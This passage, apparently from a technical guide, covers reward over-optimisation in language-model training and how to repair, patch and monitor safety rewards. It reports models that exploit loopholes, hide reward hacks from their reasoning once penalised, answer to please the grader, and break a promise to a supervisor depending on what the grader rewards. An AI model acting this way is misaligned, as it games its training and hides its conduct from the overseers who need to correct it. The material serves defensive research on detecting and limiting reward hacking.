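Over-optimisation shrank from round to round. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive with every way of combining the data, as long as each round restarted from the original model. The new comparisons in each round came from the policy that had just trained on the old reward, so they covered the kinds of reply that the old reward had scored inaccurately.

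Pooling the data from all rounds worked best. Combining small reward models did no better than using the latest one. At the larger size, averaging the models' scores or taking the lowest score came close to pooling the data.

The gains faded after about three rounds because, as the reward models came to agree with the gold model, each new round had less to correct. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth round in every design, because the policy could still move beyond the replies in the latest data, and the reward model's scores then diverged from the gold model's again.

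The policy's starting point in each round mattered as much as the reward. Policies that started each round from the original model were the most reliable. Those that continued from the previous round's final policy over-optimised again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward had improved. Their replies varied little after so much training, so reinforcement learning had few alternatives to reward. Policies with blended starting points improved steadily on average, but runs that had over-optimised badly did not recover.

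### Patching rules in rounds

Repeated patching worked less well in a study of written rules. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems, such as airline ticketing and drug patents. Thirty-two are based on real regulations as they stood before lawmakers or companies closed known loopholes. The other 40 contain planted loopholes.

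The model in training reads the rules and how they award points, then writes a plan. A second model predicts the plan's outcome and scores it. The training prompt includes an instruction to score highly but doesn't mention loopholes. When a plan succeeds by exploiting a loophole, the system adds a new rule against it, called a patch, to the next prompt. Any plan that breaks a patch gets no points.

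After ten rounds on each of the 32 historical systems, the trained model had rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. Much of this knowledge was there before training, since sampling the same number of plans from the untrained model found 53.75 per cent. On the rewritten systems set in fictional worlds, sampling found 60.60 per cent and training found 52.10 per cent. These figures support the claim that models rediscover loopholes under reward pressure, but only weakly support the claim that training finds more of them than sampling.

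Liu and colleagues also ran five historical systems for 100 rounds. The highest scores mostly came early, but new loopholes appeared throughout. Each run found between 12 and 65, for a total of 219. In the drug-patent and credit-card systems, later plans used the patches' wording but kept the same underlying exploit. Many patches had blocked the visible form of an exploit but not the mechanism that made it work.

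A safety reward could fail in the same way. If a developer bans replies that combine "I'm sorry" with harmful instructions, a policy can continue the exploit by apologising in other words. A rule against harmful help anywhere in the reply applies however the apology is worded.

Patches can also become too strict. In four of the five long runs, no plans were passing by the final round. The patches may have blocked exploits, but may also have started to reject honest plans, as the KernelBench verifier did.

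### Why retraining and patching gave different results

Wolf and colleagues changed the reward, while SocioHack left the points unchanged and added prohibitions. Suppose an exploit earns 100 points and honest conduct earns 60. Retraining the reward on a correct comparison of the two lowers the exploit's score below that of honest conduct, and may do the same for similar exploits. A prohibition sets the score of one described exploit to zero, but a variation that the description doesn't cover still earns close to 100.

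The corrections also differed in quality. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the gold model ranked new pairs of replies in every round, and its rankings were correct by definition. In SocioHack, a language model wrote each patch from a successful exploit, so if it misdiagnosed the exploit, the error carried over into the rules. The trained model could also read the patches, whereas Wolf and colleagues' policies learned about the reward only through scores.

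The two studies also used different measures. Wolf and colleagues reported average true reward, which can rise while rare exploits survive. Liu and colleagues kept a running count of distinct loopholes, which can never fall. In the same training run, average conduct could therefore improve while the list of exploits grows. For a safety reward, the loophole count matters more where a single failure could do great harm.

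Neither study used a safety reward, and Wolf and colleagues' models were very small. Still, the comparison favours repairing the ranking over adding prohibitions, and suggests continuing to search for exploits after the average stops improving.

### Penalising written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer who sees a model plan a shortcut there may want to penalise it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put this kind of pressure on the reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

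Words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

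Suppose the model began with 100 hacks, 11 of them unmentioned. If the 26 per cent rise applies to the number of hacks, it ended with 126, of which about 46 were unmentioned and 80 mentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. This estimate is rough because features of a solution are an imperfect way to count hacks.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode, which was an accident, as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The developer of a safety reward can follow the same policy by scoring only replies and actions, and leaving the reasoning to a monitor whose verdicts never enter the reward. The drawback is that a model loses no points if it reasons its way towards harm but then replies safely.

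### Models that side with their grader

The exploits described so far are specific tricks. A policy could also learn a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, which researchers call reward-seeking. In one test, a version of an OpenAI model was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

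Reward-seeking is hard to measure, because a model that behaves well for its own sake and one that behaves well to please its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards good conduct. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks in which graders reward one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The researchers then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated

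$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants } f)-\text{rate}_f(\text{grader wants the opposite}),$$

where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the copy writes code in style $f$. If the first copy uses the style in 70 per cent of its programs and the second in 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that served its users would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The gap tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gaps stayed small and fairly flat. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more responsive to graders, not to authority in general.

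The same was true of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. Whether the model kept its promise depended on what it believed the grader rewarded much more in the late version than in the early one.

The measure passed a check on models with known habits. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to hack rewards had a gap of 86 points on one style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The method requires extra training on false documents, which could change the model, so the trend across training is better evidence than any single figure.

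Højmark and colleagues warn that reward-seeking may be hard to train away. Punishing the bad conduct it causes might only teach the model that the grader now punishes that conduct. A repaired safety reward would then produce safer behaviour where the model predicts it will be graded, but not necessarily elsewhere.

### What training on many attackers might teach

Varied attackers favour general strategies over narrow tricks, since a reply that fools the reward on one kind of prompt may fail on others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

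A much simpler model than theirs shows the idea. Suppose a fixed number of training replies is divided equally among $k$ kinds of attack. A trick that works on one kind gains strength $s$ from each reply of that kind, while a general strategy gains a smaller amount $g$ from every reply. The general strategy grows faster when

$$g>\frac{s}{k}.$$

If the trick gains five times as much per reply, it wins with two kinds of attack and loses with ten.

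Genuinely safe conduct is also a general strategy, so variety helps it too, but it is hard to separate from reward-seeking. Both earn the same score on prompts where the reward ranks replies correctly, so training favours neither there, but reward-seeking earns more where the reward is wrong. Repairing the reward leaves fewer prompts that favour reward-seeking, which weakens the push towards it, but correct scores never push against it.

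The risk that varied attackers lead to reward-seeking is not a good reason to train on fewer of them. Pahwa and colleagues measured the benefit of varied attackers in their experiments, but nobody has tested the predicted link to reward-seeking on a safety reward. The risk is a reason to vary the graders as well as the attacks. If every attack ends with the same judge applying the same instructions, the policy has only one grader to learn. Using several graders with different weaknesses, chosen at random and not identifiable from the prompt, would make it harder for the policy to exploit any one of them, although it could still learn what they have in common. The developer can also measure the grader gap on saved versions of the policy, and test the policy on prompts that look like ordinary use.

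### Stopping on a judge the policy never trains on

The true reward peaks while the training score is still rising, so the developer uses a separate judge, not that score, to decide when to stop. The developer saves the policy at intervals, has the judge rate its replies to fresh prompts, both harmful and harmless, and keeps the last version saved before the ratings began to fall.

The main difficulty is the number of judgements required. Suppose the share of unsafe replies rises from 2 to 3 per cent between two saved versions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the judge has to rate about 3,800 replies from each. A model can easily rate that many, but people then have to check the replies it flags.

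Choosing the highest-rated version is a mild form of optimisation against the judge. If 20 saved versions are equally good and chance moves each rating by about half a point, the highest-rated one will look almost a full point better than average. The developer should rate the chosen version again on new prompts and report the new rating.

Ordinary prompts may also miss rare failures, so a few held-out attackers can search the saved versions for them. This search takes much more work than rating a sample of replies, so it makes sense to run it only on a handful of versions near the apparent peak.

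### Limiting how far the policy moves

A KL limit is the control that takes the least effort, because it requires no judgements. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, though, it worked only as a form of early stopping. At a given distance from the starting model, policies trained with a KL penalty scored higher on the reward in use than those trained without one, but their gold scores were no higher, so the penalty widened the gap between apparent and true quality. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

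SocioHack reports similar results. On three historical systems, the model rediscovered 70 per cent of the known loopholes without any defence, 67 to 73 per cent with KL penalties of various strengths, and 67 per cent when the trained weights were reset every three steps. Making the model's sampling less random lowered this figure the most, to 57 per cent, but also reduced the variety that training needs to find better conduct. Differences of a few points mean little because the test covered only three systems.

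A KL limit can't replace a judge, because it does little against exploits the starting model already writes readily, such as blanket refusals. But it can protect against sudden collapses between the judge's checks.

The over-optimisation law suggests setting the limit low. With $b=0.4$ in the table above, stopping at a distance of 2.7 loses 9 per cent of the peak reward, continuing to 7.4 loses 17 per cent, and continuing to 12.2 loses all of it. A developer could first set the limit at the distance where the old reward peaked, then raise it only while the separate judge's ratings keep improving.

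### Ensembles and rewards that keep learning

Scoring with an ensemble of four reward models takes about four times as much computation as scoring with one. Pooling the preference data did at least as well in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, so a developer with a limited budget should start by training one reward model on all the data.

Another option is to keep updating the reward model while the policy trains. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal representations and retrains a small part of the reward model at every step. This raised win rates on a test of general instruction-following by 5.2 to 8.0 per cent with little extra computation.

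The method needs no new labels, because it treats the replies that the reward model scored highest as better and those it scored lowest as worse. This is a serious weakness for a safety reward, because if an apology followed by harmful instructions gets the highest score, the update trains the reward model to prefer it even more strongly. Frequent updates can correct a flaw only if some of the labels come from a judge that doesn't share it.

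### Restarting from an earlier policy

After each repair, the developer has to choose which version of the policy to train next. Continuing from the latest one saves computation but keeps the habits the policy learned under the old reward. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that a better reward may not remove those habits, especially once the policy's replies have lost their variety.

Starting again from the original model avoids this, but the training must be repeated after every repair. Wolf and colleagues trained policies for 24,000 steps over four rounds, but the final policy reflected only the last 6,000. For a large model, restarting could take more compute than any other control.

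Starting from a version saved well before the separate judge's ratings peaked might take less compute, although Wolf and colleagues tested blends of policies rather than this approach. The developer can first check that the saved version still gives varied replies to the same prompt and rarely writes the exploits that the repair was meant to remove. If it fails either check, the original model is the safer choice.
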